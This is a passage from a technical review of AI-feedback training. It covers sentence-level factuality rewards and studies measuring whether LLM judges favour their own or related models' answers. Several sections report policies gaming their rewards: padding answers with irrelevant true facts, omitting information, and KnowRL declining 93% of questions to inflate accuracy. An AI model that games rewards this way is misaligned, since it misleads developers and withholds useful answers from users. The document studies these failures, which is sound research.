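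Yu, Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the verdicts. People accepted 96.7% of the pairs when the team counted rejected claims, but 83.3% when it used the percentage of rejected claims. After training with counts, 41.8% of answers on the human-graded test had invented content, compared with 53.4% after training with percentages. This may be because adding easy true claims to an answer improves its percentage but doesn't change its count. Counting rejected claims normally favours short answers, but the team had limited this by matching the answers' lengths.

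These results do not show whether it helped that the judge and policy were both LLaVA models. The team also tried OmniLMM 12B, an unrelated model, as the judge. People accepted 90.0% of its pairs, and 33.0% of the trained policy's descriptions contained invented objects. But OmniLMM is also much smaller than LLaVA-NeXT 34B, so either size or family could explain the difference. A policy can also gain from this method without a stronger judge. When OmniLMM judged its own answers, its share of answers with invented content on the human-graded test fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

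### Checking facts in text

A judge of image descriptions can look at the image. A judge of ordinary text has to rely on its memory or search for evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the second approach with models from Meta's Llama family. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The larger and later Llama-3.3-70B extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, the reward is

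$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and lowers the score most for very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5 on this term, while one with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail. In the third, *R* is 1 if the original Llama-3.1-8B, acting as judge, prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.

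The main version of the policy used *λ* = 0 and *μ* = 0.1. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on average across six benchmarks, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the new answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. However, the final tests used much the same claim-checking procedure as the reward, though with different models, and no people checked the results.

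Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this study and four others on factuality. Their version of the Llama experiment raised the share of supported claims by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. But it ran for about a tenth as many steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence of what full training would achieve. None of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model in a shared test. One of the five was FactAlign, which trains on verdicts about single sentences as well as whole answers. The benefit of scoring sentence by sentence is therefore less certain for text than for images.

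In the same study, two people checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, these figures imply a true-positive rate of about 73% and a false-positive rate of about 4%. At those rates, the gap between two answers' scores would shrink to about 69% of its true size.

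Unlike the judge in the worked example, VeriScore rarely accepts a false claim but rejects many true ones. One reason is that it treats a true claim as false if the search finds no support. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to avoid facts that are hard to find online.

### Training on individual sentences

*RLAIF-V* used the verdicts on individual claims only to choose the preference pairs. DPO then made the whole preferred answer more probable, including its mistakes. In the pair of ten-sentence answers, DPO would make one false sentence in the preferred answer more probable and seven true sentences in the rejected answer less probable.

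*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected this by leaving some sentences out of the loss. An annotator model marked every sentence as correct or incorrect, and the share of correct sentences determined which answers formed a pair. Training then ignored the incorrect sentences in the winner and the correct ones in the loser. With a perfect judge, the example pair would contribute nine true sentences to reinforce and three false ones to discourage.

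Judge errors reduce this benefit. If the judge accepts 95% of true sentences and 40% of false ones, training would on average reinforce 8.55 true sentences and 0.40 false ones in the winner. In the loser, it would discourage 1.80 false sentences and 0.35 true ones. It would still push far fewer sentences in the wrong direction than plain DPO on the same pair.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in both ways and scored it on questions about new topics:

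| | Untrained | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences, by the training annotator | 49.19% | 68.44% | 77.53% |
| Correct facts, by FActScore | 19.43% | 23.43% | 25.56% |

FActScore is a separate tool that checks individual facts. Mask-DPO does better on both measures, but the improvement is much larger when the annotator that chose the training pairs also grades the answers. Some of that improvement may reflect the annotator's habits instead of better accuracy.

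Developers can also deliberately create a difference in one sentence, without asking a judge to find it. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did something similar with whole answers in *RLCD*. They instructed a model to be harmless, for example, when generating one answer and harmful when generating another, and marked the first as better. They reasoned that two answers to the same prompt are often so similar that a judge's choice between them is mostly noise.

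When LLaMA-7B produced the training data, people clearly preferred the resulting LLaMA-7B policy to one trained on a judge's labels, but this advantage nearly disappeared when LLaMA-30B produced the data. A larger judge from the same family may therefore reduce the need for such deliberate contrasts.

*Precise RLAIF* (Peña, 2025), a Stanford student project, applied the idea to single sentences. A language model took a good answer and wrote a worse version of one randomly chosen sentence. For example, it changed advice to eat slowly into advice to eat quickly and finish on time. The original answer automatically became the preferred one. Despite the project's name, no judge scored the sentences. Peña had planned to test direct numerical scoring but ran out of time.

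The project made five such pairs from each of 1,000 answers and used them for further DPO on a Qwen2.5-0.5B model. The two answers in a pair are identical up to the changed sentence, so their shared opening cancels out in the loss and training concentrates on the change and the text after it. With Nemotron 70B as the evaluator, the model's answers beat those of the original Qwen model 75.2% of the time, up from 68.5% before this step. But the project didn't train a control model with the same amount of extra ordinary DPO, so the additional training alone might explain the improvement.

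The human test is much weaker. Five students made only 25 comparisons, so the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way. Peña reports win rates of 66.4% with the new step and 55% without it, but neither figure is possible with 25 comparisons. The text also describes a drop in translation quality, but the results table shows a slight rise. The project offers an interesting idea for making training data, but no evidence about how well a judge can score sentences.

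### Where sentence scores fail

A judge that scores each sentence cannot penalize omissions. An answer about a medicine might leave out a dangerous interaction and still consist entirely of true sentences. Mask-DPO shows this effect on biographies, where the model became more accurate partly by making fewer claims. The share of correct facts rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, but the average number of correct facts fell from 16.83 to 12.16.

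A model can also appear to improve by refusing to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model called KnowRL on 500 short questions and measured accuracy only on the questions it answered. Its accuracy was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the model it started from. But the share of questions declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A separate reward for completeness can help prevent omissions. When Wu and colleagues removed theirs, the policy's answers were still concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information. Another option is to prepare, before training, a checklist of the facts that the answer to each question should contain, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

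Some errors involve several sentences. Suppose an answer says "A ticket costs $12. Three tickets cost $36," when the true price is $10. The second sentence follows correctly from the first, so a judge that sees the preceding text may accept it. A judge that checks each claim against the facts will reject both, so a single mistake counts twice. Contradictions are even harder to catch if the judge is given each claim alone, as in *RLAIF-V*, because it can't compare the claim with the rest of the answer.

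No simple scoring rule avoids both padding and omission. If the score is the share of correct sentences, adding ten safe but irrelevant sentences to an answer with seven correct out of ten raises it from 70% to 85%, although the answer is no more useful. Counting failures instead gives no reward for padding but rewards leaving things out.

Chen and colleagues saw padding develop in training. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their policy called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Different versions of the reward had these effects:

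| Parts of the reward | Supported claims | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and comparison with a reference answer | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The version with the most accurate claims gave the least helpful answers. Adding the comparison reversed this, with a small loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they removed the reward for relevance. The policy copied long stretches of the reference passages, and its answers became 76% longer.

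A relevance term can have too little weight. Amatya and colleagues examined one answer that was supposed to be a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model instead generated a statement that it had no information about him, along with general facts about garden designers. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. In their version of the Llama experiment, the relevance term made up only about a tenth of the average reward, and answers with more irrelevant true claims tended to score higher.

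Developers have tried other remedies. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds a general quality score and a penalty for long or repetitive answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes among its baselines a binary reward, which gives an answer that has already passed no extra credit for more true sentences.

The last difficulty is the extra computation. With a 50-token prompt and ten sentences of 25 tokens, a judge processes 300 tokens to score the whole answer once. If it reprocesses the prompt and preceding text for every sentence, it processes 1,875 tokens, about six times as many. Caching the computation for repeated text can remove most of this difference, but splitting the answer into claims and searching for evidence add further work. Collecting data for the 7B policy in *RLAIF-V* took 48 hours on eight GPUs, while training took six hours.

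Scoring time matters most in GRPO, because training has to wait for the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues cut it from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. They ran eight copies of the Llama judge on 32 high-end processors, as many as they used to train the policy.

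## Measuring whether judges favour their own family

Scoring whole answers and scoring single sentences both require a judge that gives equally good text equal scores. A judge that often picks its own family's answers may be biased, or its family may write better answers, so a study needs evidence of quality besides the judge's verdicts. Most of the studies below compare answers by different developers' models, so their figures don't estimate the bias in a training set.

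### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

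The researchers gave an answer 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and averaged the scores from the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average number of points it gives that family's answers. The two answers in each comparison share one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

An obvious test for bias is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. If each judge has a row in a table and each family of answers has a column, this compares cells within a row. The alternative is to take one family's answers and compare the judges, which means staying within a column. The two methods give very different results:

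| Family | Own judge's support | Own judge's support for other families | Row difference | Other judges' support for this family | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

By the column difference, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally, whereas the row difference makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair. The measures differ because the other judges also gave high support to Qwen's answers and gave low support to Yi's. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about average support, which was much more than any other judge gave them.

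An unbiased judge can have a large row difference. Suppose all four judges agree completely and each gives Qwen's answers a support of 0.60. A judge's supports for the four families sum to 2, so the other three families average 0.467, and the Qwen judge's row difference is +0.133. Its column difference is zero because the other judges give Qwen the same support.

Awuni and colleagues explain this by splitting judge *j*'s support for family *c* into parts:

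$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the strength of family *c*'s answers in the eyes of the average judge, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge *j* gives them. The strengths add up to zero across families, and the extra support adds up to zero along every row and column. For a family *f*, the two differences are then

$$\text{row} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) \qquad \text{column} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

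Unlike the column difference, the row difference includes the family's strength. Strength adds 0.084 to Qwen's row difference and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's, almost exactly cancelling the extra support from the Yi judge.

Part of each column difference comes from the other judges favouring their own families. A Yi judge that favours Yi gives Qwen less support, which lowers the baseline the study compares the Qwen judge with. If all four judges favoured their own families equally, this effect would account for a quarter of the difference.

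The four column differences range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and all are statistically significant. They average 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). An answer that gets about 48% of the available points from other families' judges therefore gets about 55% from a judge of its own family.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis the team tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. For smaller judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it averaged 4.6 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the average to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other judge raised it slightly.

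A judge's preference for its own family can change which candidate wins. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel of four judges in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism may not explain all of these changes, because dropping one family from a balanced panel changed up to 13.4% of results.

### Human verdicts, familiarity and answer order

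Every judge judged the same answers, so one family writing better cannot by itself explain the differences between columns. But a Gemma judge might detect merits in Gemma answers that the other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one researcher under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

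The team had complete judge results for 248 of those pairs and used a regression to estimate how much sharing a family raised a judge's support for an answer. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them, so in both cases the odds of support were nearly one and a half times as high when judge and answer shared a family. If differences in quality had explained the extra support, adding the human verdicts should have lowered the coefficient.

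This is useful evidence, but two people who disagree on a third of the pairs are a rough guide to quality. The study also reports that the panel as a whole matched their verdicts 57.1% of the time, but not whether same-family judges matched them more or less often than the other judges did. It therefore does not rule out that a family's own judge is sometimes right about its answers.

Familiarity statistically accounts for much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity as each judge's mean log-probability per token on the first 400 characters of every answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so the judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. Adding familiarity to the regression on the full data lowered the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

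That does not mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Similar training data, for example, could make the judge both better at predicting a text and more likely to prefer it. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers, and reversing it changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random mistakes alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of two different verdicts is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, about as often as a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

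Averaging turns reversed verdicts into ties, which hides any family preference on those pairs. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average preference rose to 21.1 points. More consistent judges contribute more of those pairs, and the pairs themselves may be unusual, so the higher figure is not a better estimate. But it suggests that 6.7 points could be too low for judges with little position bias.

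### Rankings of medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, but used more recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written each one. For every answer, the team compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

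On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured themselves, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.26 positions when the judges had no scoring criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.62 in simulated consultations with patients.

Here too, one judge's verdicts alone would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked them well ahead of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, and the other judges ranked them even lower.

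A judge can appear to favour its own answers when measured by rank but not when measured by score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a judge is strict with every answer, so comparing raw scores between judges can hide self-preference.

The evidence on family preference is less direct, because each judge ranked two answers from its own family and had written one of them itself. Judges ranked these two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did, but Ansari and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate family preference from self-preference.

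The two averages do allow a rough estimate. Let *x* be how many positions higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let *y* be the same figure for its sibling, the other model in the family. The family result is the average of the two. The figure of 1.22 is slightly smaller than *x*, because the sibling is one of the seven other judges:

$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27 \qquad x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

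The solution is an *x* of about 1.4 and a *y* of about 1.2, so the sibling would favour an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does. This assumes that both averages weight every judge and answer equally, and it does not show how much the effect varies between families. The two GPT models favoured their own answers most, and they may also account for much of the sibling effect.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the study has no gold labels. It shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, but it does not show which ranking is closer to medical opinion.

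### Using people or other models to measure quality

Comparing judges only with one another cannot show which of them is wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds gold judgments from three models outside the families under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get in the gold judgments.

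One of their comparisons shows why this matters. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged the same pairs of their own answers:

| Judge | Win rate of Qwen's answers | Win rate of Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gold judgments | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Relative to the gold judgments, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5 points. Comparing the two judges only with each other would suggest that Qwen favours itself, because Qwen gave its own answers a higher win rate than Llama did. The column differences between the four families have the same limitation, since they show that judges disagree along family lines but not how each judge compares with an unbiased one.

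The gold judgments matched human verdicts only 74% of the time on 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

In the same study, small models appeared far more biased than large ones. When the opponent was Llama-3.1-70B, the measured self-preference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The first figure probably reflects poor judging more than favouritism. A judge that picked at random would give its own answers a 50% win rate even if almost none deserved to win, and subtracting a very low gold win rate from that would leave a large apparent bias.

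Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people to measure quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, the regression for a judge's score is

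$$\text{score} = a + \beta H + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family}$$

*H* is the human score. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model in its family did. Because *a* and *β* account for judges that are generally lenient or that follow human scores only loosely, *γ* measures self-preference and *λ* measures family preference. Suppose *a* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. The judge then gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

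GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured answers by Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are earlier models of the same line. Many judges are likewise later models of the same line as the policy they score. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers.

Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their human scores warranted, mainly on faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the text the model was given. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, although they favoured their family.

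The positive effects were small. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the stronger models' self-preference was around 0.02. A difference of that size could still decide which of two strong models ranks higher. Because nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, judges had little room to show favouritism, which may partly explain why Llama and Mistral showed no effect.

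Human scores control for differences in quality only to the extent that they measure quality well. All three raters agreed on 81% of scores, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the judge's own family writes better answers in ways the human scores don't reflect, the regression will count some of that quality as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the human scores with average scores from models outside the judge's family. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that noisy ratings created the effect.

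### Questions with known answers

An answer key avoids most of these problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The study measured bias only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

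Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem in this set, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a 70B Llama model. On the other two kinds of task, the answers of their own that the two models preferred were correct between 81% and 89% of the time. Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges.

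When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it to the correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Across the 11 judges, those that solved more problems tended to favour their own answers more often when those answers were wrong.

These results are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 96 of 100 such questions correctly, and then picks its own answer in 95 of those 96 cases and in 3 of the 4 it got wrong. Of its 98 choices for itself, 95 are correct, or 97%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the judge usually preferred its own answer even when that answer was wrong.

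A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it repeats the error when judging, not because it favours itself. A model that treats a false step in a proof as valid will probably accept the same step from any other model. To distinguish shared error from favouritism, a study would have to show the judge the same mistake in another model's answer. The distinction matters little to a developer who wants correct labels, but it matters for deciding whether an unrelated judge would do better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested only a judge's own answers, so their results do not show whether a larger model is as likely to choose the wrong answers of a smaller model in its family.

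### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers by other models, judging each pair in both orders.

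The study counted how often a model picked its own answer in both orders. For a baseline, the model compared equal answers by two other models, one of which the team had designated as the target, and the study counted how often it picked the target both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

| Judge | Picked own answer | Picked target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
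| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

A model's skill as a judge did not predict how fairly it treated its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen models identified the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and only three fell in between. The average quality of a model's own answers did not predict its fairness either. A developer therefore has to test even a very capable judge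 separately for bias.

The method does not fully separate self-preference from general taste. The baseline averages over many other models, so it does not show how other judges would treat the same answers. If LongCat's answers had a style that most judges prefer, LongCat would pick them unusually often even if it did not favour its own writing. The row difference has the same weakness, although matching the scores makes it less serious here. Having the other 19 models judge LongCat's pairs would have tested for this.

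"Equal" is also approximate. The two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in just over half of cases. In a check on difficult cases, they agreed with human experts on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time. The team also notes that it did not separate self-preference from family preference. Some opponents came from the judge's own family, as with the two DeepSeek-V3 models. If a judge also favours its family, these pairs would make its self-preference look smaller.

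### Models trained on a relative's answers

A judge can also favour a model from another family that was trained on answers from a model in the judge's own family. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. The students built from the same base model differed only in which model's answers they were trained on.

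Each comparison involves two students and two judges. Suppose the GPT-4o judge gives the GPT-4o student a 60% win rate over the Gemini student, while the Gemini judge gives it 40%. The average is 50%, and the GPT-4o judge's figure is 20% above that. Li and colleagues calculate this percentage for each student, using its related judge, and call the mean of the two the preference leakage score. Here the score is 20%, the same as the gap in percentage points between the two judges. The score and the gap match whenever the average win rate is 50%.

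Like the column difference, the score compares different judges on the same answers, so a better student does not by itself raise it. When the judge was the same model that had written the training answers, the results were:

| Judges and authors of the training answers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
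| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large whenever Gemini is involved and practically absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, while Gemini favours different ones. If so, the size of the effect depends on how much the two judges' preferences differ, and a single average would describe neither case well. Li and colleagues also found higher scores with smaller students. Mathematics questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

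To see how the effect depends on the relationship, Li and colleagues used the Mistral students and the pair with the largest gap, GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the judge and the author of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

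Of the two figures for authors that had learned from the judge, one comes from a version of the experiment that reused the same prompts and the other from a version that used new ones. In the third row, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the last row, the judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Sharing a family name therefore mattered much less than learning from the judge's answers. An unrelated model that has imitated the judge may be favoured more than a model from the judge's family. A family name is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the score fell by two thirds when the judge came from an older series.

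The weaker relationship may not explain all of that drop. The older judges were also less capable, and a judge that makes more random errors gives every student a win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the score. All five figures come from one pair of developers and one student model, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact sizes.

Fine-tuning on a model's answers gives a student many chances to copy that model's style. When the related models only labelled pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%.

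### Why results for the same family differ

Three of the studies included Claude models, with different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers higher scores than people's ratings justified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected its own answers unusually often when they were paired with answers of equal quality. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked their own answers 0.97 and 0.65 positions higher than other judges did, but the scores they gave those answers were almost the same as other judges'.

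The results for Llama are just as inconsistent. A Llama 3.1 judge favoured its own family by 3.4 points, the smallest margin of the four families. Llama 3 judges showed no family preference when compared with human ratings, and Llama-3.3-70B tended not to pick its own answers. But Llama-3.1-70B rated its own answers too highly when comparing them with Qwen's.

Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between versions, and the rest may come from how bias was measured. A rating scale can show little bias if most answers get full marks, while a forced choice between two good answers can turn a slight preference into a clear result. So a developer cannot assume that a published figure for one version of a judge applies to the next, or that a result from ratings applies to comparisons.

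The table lists the main results. Only the rows marked "family" include a judge's treatment of its relatives' answers.

| Study | Control for quality | Judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Other judges' verdicts on the same answers | One from each of 4 families | Family: +3.4 to +8.4 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' ranks for the same answers | 8 models, 4 families | Own: +1.22 positions; family, including own: +1.27 |
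| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human ratings | 9 models, 4 families | Family: positive for GPT and Claude, none for Llama and Mistral |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Verdicts of three outside models | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Own: +2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, −2.2 for Qwen2.5-72B |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Answer keys | 11 models, 3 families | Own: about 95–97% deserved for the strongest judges in mathematics |
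| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Pairs with nearly equal scores | 20 models | Own: −22.9 to +30.7 points |
| Li and colleagues | Two judges' verdicts on the same students | GPT, Gemini and Llama models | Students of the judge: −0.1% to 27.9%; students of a family member: 2.8% to 8.9% |

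## Why judges favour related models and what reduces it

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a judge favours its own or its family's answers. The criteria may be too vague, the wording may be familiar to the judge, the judge may recognise its own text, or the judge and the model that wrote the answer may make the same mistakes. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Nearly all tests of these remedies cover evaluation, not training.

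### Vague criteria

A judge that only has to say which answer is better can rely on its own taste, and more specific criteria should leave less room for that. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* using rubrics, lists of separate requirements that the judge marks as met or not met. Twelve models from five families answered prompts from two benchmarks and judged one another's answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has coding problems, and the judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests.

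Programs supplied the gold labels, so the researchers could calculate each judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed requirements that the judge marked as met. They divided the rate for related models' answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, and a ratio of 1.2 means the judge wrongly passes failures by related models 20% more often than failures by unrelated ones.

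The table shows the ratios when the strongest judge in each family checked its weaker relatives, which is close to the pairing of a large judge with a small policy:

| Judge | Relatives judged | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B and 4B | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Qwen 3 30B and 4B | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | 1.16 | 11.91 |
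| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 |

All ten ratios are above 1, although on IFEval only those for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. Family preference therefore persists even when every requirement has a definite answer. Most of the ratios are modest, but GPT-5 wrongly passed gpt-oss-120b's failures almost 12 times as often as those of unrelated models, and its own 20 times as often. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the errors behind these ratios are rare. A rise from 1% to 12% would produce the gpt-oss-120b ratio.

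Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio for its own programs was still 13.7, while gpt-oss-120b's was 1.1, down from 6.0 overall. So difficulty explains some of the apparent favouritism, but not GPT-5's.

On IFEval, judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers than when they checked answers against a rubric or gave one answer an overall score. The judges had the same criteria in every format, so the difference probably comes from the comparison itself. A developer who needs preference pairs could therefore score the answers separately and pair them by score.

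On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Rubrics about communication or emergency referrals produced more self-preference than rubrics about accuracy, so vague criteria seem to make the problem worse. But the gold labels were the majority verdicts of five models, which may share some preferences.

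### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer text they find predictable, and measured this with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If a judge gives a typical token a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers by two anonymous models. Of eight judges, GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference may overstate the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and some of the remaining votes may be careless or unusual.

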